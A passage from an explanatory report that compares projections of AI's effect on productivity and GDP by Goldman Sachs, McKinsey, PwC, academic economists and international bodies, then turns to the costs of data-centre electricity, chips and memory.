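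Part of the gap is due to timing. The 1.5 points apply only once about half of firms use AI, and Goldman expected broad US adoption to speed up only in the second half of the 2020s. That was a judgement, but business surveys supported it. Executives expected AI to have little effect for one to three years and a much larger effect after that.

Goldman's economists would have cut the figure even if firms had adopted AI at once, because their forecasts already included technological progress. Goldman Sachs noted that investment in information technology had been the main source of productivity growth in major economies for 20 to 30 years. If a firm that was going to buy better accounting software in 2030 buys an AI system instead, some of the benefit is already in the forecast, and adding all of it would count that part twice. The 0.4 points are therefore what AI adds to a forecast that already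 assumed new technology, and AI's whole contribution could be larger.

Goldman's economists also expected underlying productivity growth to keep slowing, as it tends to in richer countries, so part of AI's benefit would offset the slowdown. The slowdown shows up in past data, but its continuation is an assumption. According to Anstey, Goldman counted only three major breaks in that pattern since the 1500s and didn't think AI was about to cause another.

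In the same research, Goldman also estimated that AI could eventually raise world GDP by as much as 15% if displaced workers find new jobs and there is enough capital to go with the higher productivity. Goldman can therefore be quoted as expecting 15%, even though it expects a few tenths of a point by 2034.

### How Goldman's view has changed since

Goldman has kept its forecast broadly the same. In a 2024 interview published by Goldman Sachs, Joseph Briggs said that firms were adopting AI more slowly than they were investing in it, but the bank still expected a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s. It estimates that the economy can sustain growth of 2.3% in the early 2030s, the same rate that Goldman forecast in 2023 for 2034. Growth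 could be higher mainly if firms adopt AI faster or if AI comes to match humans at intellectual work generally, and lower if AI investment disappoints.

According to Fortune (2026), Goldman also still expected AI to displace 6–7% of US workers in the long run, or roughly 11 million jobs. The bank estimated in early 2026 that AI spending would add about 1.5 percentage points to the growth of business investment that year. This is separate from the 1.5 points of productivity growth, because investment growth measures the increase in firms' spending on equipment and buildings, not whether that spending makes workers more productive.

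By October 2026, Jan Hatzius expected AI's boost to US growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). He was describing the effects of building AI, not retreating from the earlier projections. Companies were spending heavily on data centres, and rising share prices were encouraging shareholders to spend more. Goldman estimated that the rise in share prices had added 0.4 points to the growth of US consumer spending over the past year, or about 0.25% of GDP. Both effects would weaken once investment stopped rising so fast.

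The productivity gains in the 2023 projections come from *using* AI, which Goldman expected to start affecting GDP in 2027, just as the boost from investment fades. Hatzius' main forecast was still that the investment would eventually raise productivity, but he warned that some of the gains would come through labour market disruption, which hurts the economy in the short run. The 2023 estimate largely leaves out that disruption because it counts most displaced workers as already re-employed.

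### McKinsey: adding up 63 uses

McKinsey reached its estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion by identifying 63 uses of generative AI, such as writing marketing emails, in 16 business functions and estimating what each would be worth to companies if they used it across their industries. About three-quarters of the total came from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. McKinsey relied largely on its own judgement to choose the uses and value each one, and it gave no date for the total.

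McKinsey then made a second estimate that is closer to Goldman's. It divided about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 work activities and estimated when generative AI and other technologies could do each one, based on experts' judgments of when machines would match people at skills such as understanding language. It then accounted for the time needed to turn a capability into a product, the cost compared with local wages, and the measured speed at which earlier technologies had spread.

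Those judgements had changed a lot since 2017, when McKinsey's researchers thought that machines would not understand natural language as well as a typical person until 2027 at the earliest. In 2023, they decided that this had already happened, so at least in this case their earlier judgement had been too cautious. They also brought forward the date by which half of today's working time could be automated, from about 2053 to about 2045, with a range from 2030 to 2060.

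The activity-based method led to the estimate that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.6% a year through 2040. The range is wide because the gain depends on how fast firms adopt AI and what workers do with the time they save. If someone finishes a report two hours early, output per hour rises even if they go home, but the economy produces more only if they spend those hours on other useful work.

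The two methods overlap, so adding their results could count the same gain twice. When AI answers a customer's email, the first method counts a saving in customer service, and the second counts the employee's saved time as extra productivity. McKinsey subtracted the overlap and estimated that the two together were worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year. The second method therefore adds $3.5 trillion to each end of the famous range, which leaves out about half of McKinsey's total. This counts against any charge that McKinsey publicised its largest number.

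The combined total is also reasonably consistent with the productivity estimate. It equals about 6–7.5% of 2023 world GDP, and reaching that by 2040 would take extra growth of 0.3–0.4% a year, near the middle of McKinsey's range. But the two figures share many assumptions, so neither is an independent check on the other.

McKinsey was less careful when it compared generative AI with older AI. It wrote that generative AI would add 15 to 40% to the $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion that other AI and analytics could be worth. The 15% comes from dividing the lowest estimate for generative AI by the highest for older AI, and the 40% from dividing the highest by the lowest. Comparing low with low and high with high gives about 25% both times. Adding the two values together is also correct only if the two kinds of AI don't replace each other. If a firm swaps an older AI tool for a generative one, the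 value of the old tool should be subtracted from the total.

### PwC: three scenarios built on expert judgement

PwC's 2025 projection, *Value in motion*, relied on judgement more than Goldman's or McKinsey's did. PwC held workshops to imagine three versions of 2035, then chose numbers to fit each one. In Trust-Based Transformation, countries cooperate and companies use AI responsibly. In Tense Transition, countries split into national and regional blocs. In Turbulent Times, companies use AI recklessly and the public stops trusting it.

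To estimate how widely companies would adopt AI, PwC simulated a single company as a network of linked quantities, including its AI budget, public trust in its products and the number of AI incidents. PwC had no measurements of how strong many of these links were, so it gave each of those a T-shirt size from extra small to extra large. Each size has twice the effect of the one below it, so an extra-large link is 16 times as strong as an extra-small one, and misjudging a link by one size doubles or halves its strength.

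PwC ran the simulation for responsible, typical and reckless companies, then combined the results in proportions that its own specialists suggested. About two-thirds of companies are fully responsible in the best scenario, and about two-thirds do no more than the law requires in the worst. The simulated companies don't compete with each other, so a company can't be forced to adopt AI because its rivals have.

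PwC then put the results into a general equilibrium model like the one it used in 2018, along with two further assumptions for each scenario. The table shows these assumptions next to the gains from AI alone.

| Scenario | Productivity gain for a firm that adopts AI | New human tasks for every 10 that AI takes over | AI gain by 2035, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Based Transformation | 33% | 12 | 15 |
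| Tense Transition | 17% | 10 | 8 |
| Turbulent Times | 1% | 8 | 1 |

PwC's assumed productivity gain is about twice as large in the best scenario as in the middle one, and so is the resulting AI gain. PwC based the productivity figures on a 2023 study of AI and company productivity by Dirk Czarnitzki and co-authors, together with other research, and used the high, middle or low end of the range depending on the scenario. The range is partly based on measurement, but PwC chose to match the high end to responsible companies and the low end to reckless ones. The projection therefore can't be evidence that responsible use makes AI more profitable, because PwC assumed that it does. Czarnitzki is also a co-author of one of the five studies that Goldman used, so the two projections share some of their evidence.

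PwC also published lower results that include the costs of climate change and of moving to cleaner energy. In PwC's summary, the world economy is 11% larger than the baseline in the best scenario, 5% larger in the middle one and possibly smaller in the worst. PwC described the best case as a rise from $132 trillion to $144 trillion, which is only 9%. The extra $12 trillion is about 11% of the world's output in 2023, so PwC seems to have divided by that year's output, as it apparently did for the 15 points.

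The most consequential number may be the 20% that PwC cut from baseline growth to remove the AI progress already in it. PwC said nobody knows how much of the standard projection comes from AI, and supported its figure with a 2011 paper by James Manyika and Charles Roxburgh, published more than a decade before ChatGPT. If the standard projection is growth of 3% a year, the cut lowers projected output in 2035 by about 10% of 2023 output. Before any climate costs, the 15-point gain from AI in the best scenario would then leave the world only about 5 points richer than the standard projection, and the 8-point gain in the middle scenario would leave it slightly poorer.

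## Why independent economists reach different numbers

Unlike the consultancies and Goldman Sachs, most academic economists estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying four numbers. Their estimates still range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. Because the method is so simple, readers can see where the economists disagree and work out what assumptions a consultancy's figure would need.

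### The formula

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by the share of the economy that those tasks account for, multiplied by the average cost saving. A tool that halves the cost of a task making up 0.2% of the economy therefore raises TFP by only 0.1%, however impressive the tool is. Splitting each of the two parts in two gives the usual formula:

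TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

Suppose the economy spends $100 to produce its output. By Acemoglu's estimates, $20 of that goes to tasks that AI could do, and firms would find AI profitable for 23% of them, or $4.60. Wages make up 53.5% of the cost of those tasks, or $2.46, and the rest pays for things like computers and office space. AI saves 27% of the wages, or 66 cents. Saving 66 cents of every $100 would let the economy produce about 0.66% more with the same resources. Acemoglu spreads this gain over ten years, so TFP growth rises by less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

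### How the same formula gives 0.66% and 6.8%

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula with different inputs. The last column of the table shows what Acemoglu's result would be with each input changed on its own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
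| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** | |

Each of the four changes adds at most about 1.3 points by itself, and these separate increases sum to about 2.5 points. Making all four changes at once adds more than 6 points, because their effects multiply.

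The two exposure figures measure different things. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, who rated how much of each O*NET task a language model could do. Aghion and Bunel took 60% from a study that started from the abilities each occupation requires. They acknowledged that this wasn't a share of GDP, but assumed the GDP share would be similar. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, cite related research at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in which 60% is the share of *jobs* in advanced economies with high exposure. Someone in a highly exposed job may still spend much of the day on work that AI can't do. If Aghion and Bunel's figure also counts whole jobs, it is too high for this formula.

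Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure is probably too low. Eloundou's team sorted tasks into five categories with evenly spaced scores, and gave 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do 50–90%. Acemoglu read that score as meaning that AI could do exactly half of the task, according to *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Since he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, he excluded the whole category. Arnon included it and gave more weight to the category above it, which raised exposure to 40%. With that figure, Acemoglu's estimate would double to 1.3%.

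Both papers based their estimates of the share of tasks worth automating on a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and co-authors, which found that US firms could profitably automate 23% of vision tasks at current costs. Aghion and Bunel objected that keeping this figure for a decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they had recently, the share reaches about 50% in ten years, or about 80% if costs halve every year. The objection is strong, but both papers applied evidence about image recognition to software that mostly handles text.

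The figures for labour cost savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain for customer service agents and a 40% gain for professional writing. He left out a 56% gain for programmers because the experiment tested one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel included it and raised the customer service figure to 25%, the gain the agents reached after a few months. Each choice is defensible, but an average of two or three experiments is weak evidence about the thousands of tasks that nobody has tested.

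The choice of labour share makes little difference to the estimates. Aghion and Bunel use 57%, as Acemoglu did in his first draft. That value accounts for the draft's slightly higher result of 0.71%, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes.

Aghion and Bunel also gave a range for each input. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with every input at its lowest value and 1.24 with every input at its highest. They called 0.68 their median estimate, but it uses the top of their range for cost savings and a value near the top for exposure. With every input at the midpoint of its range, the formula gives about 0.43. Acemoglu's inputs are all at or near the bottom of the same ranges.

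### What the formula leaves out

The formula is a first-order approximation. It starts from what the economy spends on each task today and treats AI's effect as a small change. It works well for savings of a few per cent on a few per cent of tasks. It becomes less reliable when costs fall so far that firms reorganise around the technology, or when AI creates new work that has no share of today's spending.

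*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* describes four ways that AI could raise productivity. It could automate more tasks, help people with tasks they still do, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks. The 0.66% figure covers only the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, goes through all four and examines why Acemoglu's estimate is so far below those of many other economists.

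Research by the economists Jones and Tonetti suggests that formulas that count only a one-off saving from automation have a serious gap, because they leave out later improvements in machines. A firm has reason to automate a task as soon as a machine costs no more than a worker, but at that point the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, historically by at least 5 percentage points a year. After ten years at that rate, the task costs almost 40% less than it would have with a worker.

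Aghion and Bunel think the largest omission from their estimate is AI's effect on research. If AI helps scientists find new ideas, it could raise the growth rate permanently, while automating the production of goods and services lifts growth only until every firm has adopted it. But they also left out a factor that could make their estimate too high. A few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and these companies could keep new competitors out.

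Acemoglu has replied to several of these objections. He asked where new tasks would come from, and MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes him as saying "I don't think we know those yet". He also warned that some new tasks could be harmful, such as using AI to manipulate people. In response to the objection about better technology, he argued in Project Syndicate that most effects within ten years must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. He conceded that AI could improve enormously or transform science, but didn't consider this likely.

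He also believes that 0.66% may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, like resolving a customer's complaint. Deciding how to treat a patient depends much more on context, and there is often no obvious right answer for AI to learn from. In his first draft, allowing for such hard tasks lowered the figure from 0.71% to less than 0.53%.

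Acemoglu's argument about AI's capabilities has held up less well than his argument about adoption. Eloundou's ratings describe the language models of 2023, and current models can do far more. The 23% figure is also weaker now, because the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99%, according to Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF report on a workshop of economists and AI experts. But the participants thought that unclear regulation, distrust and slow-moving organisations were now holding firms back more than cost was.

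Barhoumi and colleagues also explain why very large savings on some tasks may do little for the whole economy. Even if AI drafts a building application in seconds, the builders still need months to put up the house. As AI makes some tasks almost free, the tasks it can't do become a larger part of total cost. They therefore expect growth to depend more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how much it improves each one.

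### How a TFP gain becomes a larger GDP gain

A rise in TFP also encourages firms to invest. If AI makes offices more productive, an extra computer or building earns firms a little more than before, so they buy more. Economists call the resulting rise in equipment and buildings per worker capital deepening.

The size of the effect depends on capital's share of income. Suppose the share is 40% and a 1% rise in TFP raises output by 1%. If firms then increase their capital by 1% to keep pace, output rises by another 0.4%. Keeping pace with that takes 0.4% more capital, which raises output by 0.16%, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67%.

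The published estimates are close to this. Cerutti and colleagues expect TFP gains of 0.8–2.4% over a decade to raise world GDP by 1.3–4%. In *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, Acemoglu (2024) pairs a TFP gain of 0.5–0.6% with about 1% more US GDP. A multiplier of about 1.6 therefore converts a TFP estimate into a GDP or labour productivity estimate. To produce the additional output, people have to save more to pay for the equipment, and firms have to replace it when it wears out. The full increase can also take longer than ten years to arrive.

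Comparing TFP forecasts directly with labour productivity forecasts exaggerates the disagreement between economists. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a useful survey of estimates, lists Acemoglu's 0.07 and Goldman's 1.5 in the same column. Goldman's figure is 21 times as large, but it is for labour productivity, while Acemoglu's is for TFP. Converted to labour productivity, Acemoglu's figure is about 0.1, and Goldman's is 14 times as large.

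### Estimates from international organisations and forecasters

The most detailed application of the task-based method comes from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25–0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity growth. They estimated the gains in each sector, then combined them using a model of trade between sectors. The links between sectors raise the total, because cheaper accounting, for example, also lowers a car maker's costs. The Baumol effect can lower it. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper and people don't want much more of it, they spend a larger share of their income on things AI has barely improved, such as haircuts, and average productivity growth slows.

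*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to seven countries. It assumes that AI saves 30% on an exposed task, and it replaces the share of tasks that are profitable to automate with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business. In the United States, adoption reaches 30% by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as quickly as mobile phones. The estimated gain in labour productivity is 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year in the US and UK, and 0.2–0.8 in Japan and Italy, which have fewer firms in finance, software and professional services.

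The OECD economists also dropped labour's share from the formula. A worker who finishes a report sooner also frees up a desk and a computer, so they applied the 30% saving to the whole cost of the task. On Acemoglu's inputs, that choice alone would nearly double the result, since 1 ÷ 0.535 ≈ 1.9. The choice is reasonable if firms can use the spare desks and computers for something else.

Their more recent estimates are somewhat higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and found TFP growth gains of up to 0.9 points a year. They concluded that the Baumol effect stays small if workers and capital can move between sectors, or if customers readily buy more of whatever gets cheaper. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated gains in real income per person for OECD and G20 countries in *AI meets trade*. Their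 central scenario gives 0.1–0.95 points a year, depending on the country.

Arnon's estimate for the United States is much lower, although he used twice Acemoglu's exposure figure. He assumed that firms will eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks, which comes to just under 10% of GDP, and that labour cost savings will rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. He also assumed that adoption will be gradual, as it was for earlier technologies such as the personal computer and cloud computing. He estimates that AI added 0.01 points to TFP growth in 2025 and will add about 0.2 points at its peak in 2032, making TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Arnon gave the same percentages for GDP, so he seems to have left out capital deepening. Including it would raise his GDP gain for 2035 to about 2.4%.

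For the euro area, Cunningham lists economist Antonin Bergeaud's estimate that AI would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Bergeaud used GPT-4 to rate almost 17,000 tasks, then lowered the result slightly to reflect how well prepared each country was for AI. IMF researchers estimated that Europe would gain only about 1% over five years, and calculated that regulation could cut that gain by more than 30%.

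Some institutions' figures depend on other institutions' estimates. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that AI could make GDP almost 30% larger after ten years. But according to Cunningham, its economists assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, partly because Goldman had estimated that. Their model shows what would follow if Goldman were right, so its results aren't evidence that Goldman's estimate is correct.

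The US Congressional Budget Office has to make a forecast because the budget projections that Congress uses depend on it. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and in its February outlook it expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. That would make the economy about 1% larger by 2036, while Goldman's forecast implies about 2% by 2034. The White House expects total growth of 3.0% a year, and CBO expects 1.8%. Lawder and Cowan reported that the small AI effect also undercuts the administration's argument that an AI boom justifies lower interest rates.

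The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors started from recent trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets, rather than from tasks, and estimated how much these would add to growth. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk by Haskel, their central estimate is up to 1 percentage point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

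The table converts these estimates to GDP or labour productivity, multiplying by 1.6 where the original is for TFP.

| Estimate | Place | As published, points a year | As GDP or labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 0.07 (TFP) | 0.1 |
| CBO | US | 0.1 (productivity) | 0.1–0.2 |
| Arnon | US | 0.15 (TFP) | 0.2 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World | 1.3–4% over ten years (GDP) | 0.1–0.4 |
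| Cerutti and colleagues | US | 1.9–5.6% over ten years (GDP) | 0.2–0.5 |
| Bergeaud | Euro area | 0.3 (TFP) | 0.5 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | US and UK | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) | 0.4–1.3 |
| Haskel and co-authors | US | Up to 1.0 (labour productivity) | Up to 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Advanced economies | 0.68 (TFP) | 1.1 |
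| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | US | Up to 0.9 (TFP) | Up to 1.4 |

Aghion and Bunel also used a second method, assuming that AI would match an earlier technology. The computer boom raised US labour productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, and electricity raised Europe's by 1.3 points. These estimates are in the upper part of the table's range, but they depend entirely on that assumption.

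Some estimates are higher still. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, contrasts Acemoglu's result with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7–1.8 points a year, which applies the same framework to data on how people use its Claude models. People tend to use AI for the tasks it does well, so such data may overstate the savings on other tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude. The MIT Stone Center reports that 2026 scenarios by Anton Korinek and co-authors range from 0.12 to 2.1 points of TFP growth a year.

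### What a reader would have to believe

The formula also works in reverse. Dividing a projected output gain by the effect of capital deepening gives the TFP gain it requires, and dividing that by the cost saving on each task gives the share of all work that AI would have to change. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of about 14% of a task's total cost (27% of 53.5%), and Aghion and Bunel's imply about 23%.

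| Projection | Extra output | Share of work, at Aghion and Bunel's savings | Share of work, at Acemoglu's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2023 (generative AI, by 2040) | 2–11% | 5–29% | 7–45% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (world) | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 | 11% | 31% | 48% |
| PwC, 2025 (best scenario) | about 11.5% | 31% | 49% |
| PwC, 2017 | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (US labour productivity) | 16% | 43% | 68% |
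| Accenture, 2016 (US) | 35% | 90% | More than all work |

Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6% of work within ten years. Arnon expects just under 10%, rising to 15% over two decades. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 30%.

McKinsey's estimate for generative AI falls within the independent range. Its lower end, 0.1% a year, is about the same as Acemoglu's estimate, and its upper end is in the middle of the OECD's range for the United States. Acemoglu nevertheless named McKinsey alongside Goldman as possibly "far too optimistic", because he quoted it as expecting 3 to 4 extra percentage points of growth a year until 2040. Like the figure in Pictet's table, that seems to be McKinsey's estimate for all automation technologies combined.

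Goldman's forecast that AI will add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034 is also well inside the range, though above CBO's. Goldman's forecast of a 7% gain in world GDP is nearly twice the IMF's high scenario of 4%. A 7% gain would require AI to change about a fifth of the world's work with savings of 40%, or nearly a third with savings of 27%. Goldman estimated that 18% of the world's work was exposed to AI, so firms everywhere would have to use AI for essentially every exposed task.

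Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points for the US needs stronger assumptions. Goldman judged 25% of US work to be exposed, so on this formula firms would have to automate all of that work and save almost 70% of its labour cost. Savings in the experiments averaged 27–40%. Better models make the estimate more plausible than it was in 2023, but it still requires nearly complete adoption.

PwC's best scenario for 2035 requires roughly the same inputs that Aghion and Bunel use, but for the whole world. That is demanding, because the IMF research classes 60% of jobs in advanced economies as highly exposed to AI, but only 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. PwC's middle scenario, at about half a percentage point a year, is slightly above the IMF's high scenario for the world and within the range of the OECD's country estimates.

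The 2017 and 2018 projections are harder to test this way because much of their gain comes from new and better products, which the formula doesn't count. The productivity part of PwC's gain, 5.8% of GDP, would alone require AI to change 16–25% of the world's work by 2030, several times Acemoglu's figure. PwC also projects that better products will add another 8% of world GDP, which none of the independent estimates can confirm or refute. PwC's total of 1 percentage point a year for the whole world is higher than the OECD's central estimate for the country that gains most.

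PwC and the IMF also disagree about which countries will benefit most. PwC expected China to gain 26% by 2030, nearly twice as much as North America. Cerutti and colleagues expect the United States to gain the most and put China near the middle, because manufacturing is a larger part of its economy and current AI does less for factory work than for office work. PwC's figure for China is plausible only if office software raises Chinese productivity as much as new factory equipment appeared to.

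The task-based method cannot produce Accenture's projection with any published inputs. Even with savings of 40%, AI would have to change 90% of all work in the United States by 2035 to reach it.

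## The cost of AI's electricity, chips and pollution

Running AI takes electricity, chips and buildings. Whether a projection subtracts their cost depends on how its author measured the saving from AI. Suppose a firm spends $100 on customer service. AI cuts its wage bill by $27, and the firm pays the AI provider $5, so it saves $22. The $5 pays for the provider's chips and electricity, so subtracting their cost from the $22 would count it twice, while a forecast that uses the $27 leaves it out.

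Acemoglu's savings are closer to the $27, because the experiments behind them didn't subtract the provider's fee. He did account for AI's cost when estimating which tasks are worth automating, but that only excludes the tasks for which AI would cost more than the worker.

Even the $22 can be too high. If the provider charges $5 for a service that costs it $8 to supply, its investors cover the other $3. That loss would lower profits and therefore GDP, but a projection built from customers' savings would leave it out. Data centres may also push up electricity bills for households and firms that never use AI. The power plants that supply data centres emit pollution that shortens lives and warms the climate. Economists call this pollution an externality because it harms people outside the transaction and the harm has no price.

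### How much electricity AI will need

The standard projections of data centres' electricity demand come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy. Its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That would be around 3% of the world's electricity, and it is close to the IEA's 2025 projection. Evans (2026) reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief that the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, also changed very little from the year before.

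Electricity demand from data centres grew by 17% in 2025, while total world demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, and the agency expects it to triple by 2030.

The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The IEA thinks equipment shortages make much faster growth in data centres' electricity use unlikely before 2030, and it sees more room for growth to exceed expectations after that.

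### Who pays for the power

Electricity systems have large fixed costs, so extra demand can raise or lower prices. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so it has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to cover them. If a data centre buys another 1 TWh that existing plants and lines can supply, the charge falls to $91. If the data centre needs new plants and lines costing $300 million a year, the charge rises to $118 for all customers.

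The IEA expects both outcomes, depending on whether a region has spare capacity. Data centres are riskier customers than most because they are large and are built faster than power plants. They also tend to request bigger grid connections than they need at first. If a utility builds for the full request and the servers arrive years later, other customers may pay for idle equipment in the meantime. Regulators can avoid this by making data centres pay for the upgrades they cause.

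Comparing prices across places doesn't show how much data centres have added to bills. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, found that commercial electricity costs about 30% less than the national average in Texas and Virginia, the states whose data centres use the most power. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks low prices probably attracted the data centres. Comparing prices over time is also difficult for 2026, because the war in the Middle East disrupted gas supplies and raised the cost of generating power in many regions (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026).

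US data centres use 5–6% of the country's electricity, and other customers use about 4,300 TWh a year. If data centres raised prices by 5%, or about $7 per MWh at the average commercial rate, those customers would, by a rough calculation, pay around $29 billion more a year, or 0.1% of GDP. That is a tenth of the benefit if AI makes the economy 1% larger. Part of the extra money would go to the owners of existing power plants as profit, so not all of it would be a loss to the economy. But the people paying higher bills would still be worse off, even if a projection of total GDP turned out to be right.

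Delays may affect a projection more than prices do. US developers are so short of grid connections that many plan to build their own gas-fired plants. A plant that powers a data centre without the grid needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so building one may be no faster than waiting for a grid connection. When the IEA checked satellite images, only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. If shortages like these slow AI adoption, the lost gains could far exceed the cost of the power. In PwC's 2018 tests, a ten-year delay in adoption removed more than a quarter of the gain.

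### The IMF's model of AI and electricity

*Power Hungry* (2025), an IMF paper, models AI's effects on electricity use and output together. It uses a general equilibrium model, the kind PwC used, with 25 regions and 36 sectors. The paper first simulates the world economy to 2030 without AI. It then raises the productivity of the information technology sector until the sector's electricity use matches forecasts for data centres from McKinsey and the bank JP Morgan. In those forecasts, demand grows by 22% a year in the United States, 13% in Europe and 10% in China.

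In this simulation, AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth between 2025 and 2030. About 65% of the gain comes from the IT sector producing more AI services. The other 35% comes from the rest of the economy, after allowing for changes in energy prices, so the total already accounts for what other firms and households lose from higher electricity prices. The IMF also tested what would happen if wind and solar grew no faster than in the past five years, or if investment in power lines didn't rise to meet the new demand.

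But the 0.5 points is weak evidence of how much AI raises productivity. The economists chose the size of the productivity gain to fit forecasts of electricity demand, so if data centres need less power than McKinsey expects, the model's gain would be smaller even if AI were just as useful. The result falls within the IMF's earlier range of 0.1 to 0.8 points, but that range is wide enough to include almost any moderate estimate.

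According to IMF data, electricity made up 1.5% of total costs at companies that run AI platforms in 2023, up from 0.8% in 2019, and 13–14% at companies that only operate data centres. If the price of power doubled, the platform companies' costs would rise by 1.5%. Many of them also sell advertising and other software, so electricity's share of their AI costs is probably higher. Still, expensive electricity is unlikely to cancel out savings of 27–40% on labour.

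### Chips and memory

Equipment costs much more than electricity. Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

GDP doesn't subtract the cost of equipment wearing out. Suppose $700 billion of chips and buildings lasts five years on average. Replacing it would cost $140 billion a year, or about 0.45% of US GDP. If AI made the US economy 1% larger, nearly half the gain would be spent on replacements, leaving people only about 0.55% more to consume or to invest in anything else. This is only an illustration, since AI companies also build in other countries, buildings outlast chips and some of the equipment isn't for AI. But a GDP projection can be accurate and still overstate how much better off people will be. The gap is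 larger for AI than for technologies such as railways, whose equipment lasted for decades.

The boom has also made some chips more expensive for everyone. The IEA reported that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre supplies had surged. Software prices had risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

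People who buy phones and laptops are paying part of that cost. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more that year, with shipments of both phones and computers falling by about 14%. Higher prices are partly a transfer from buyers to chipmakers, but the phones that nobody makes are a real loss of output. None of the projections subtracts it. IDC's own projection of AI's value may even go up when memory becomes more expensive, because it counts spending on AI infrastructure as part of the total. (Tariffs and export controls also affect what chips cost.)

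### Damage from power plants

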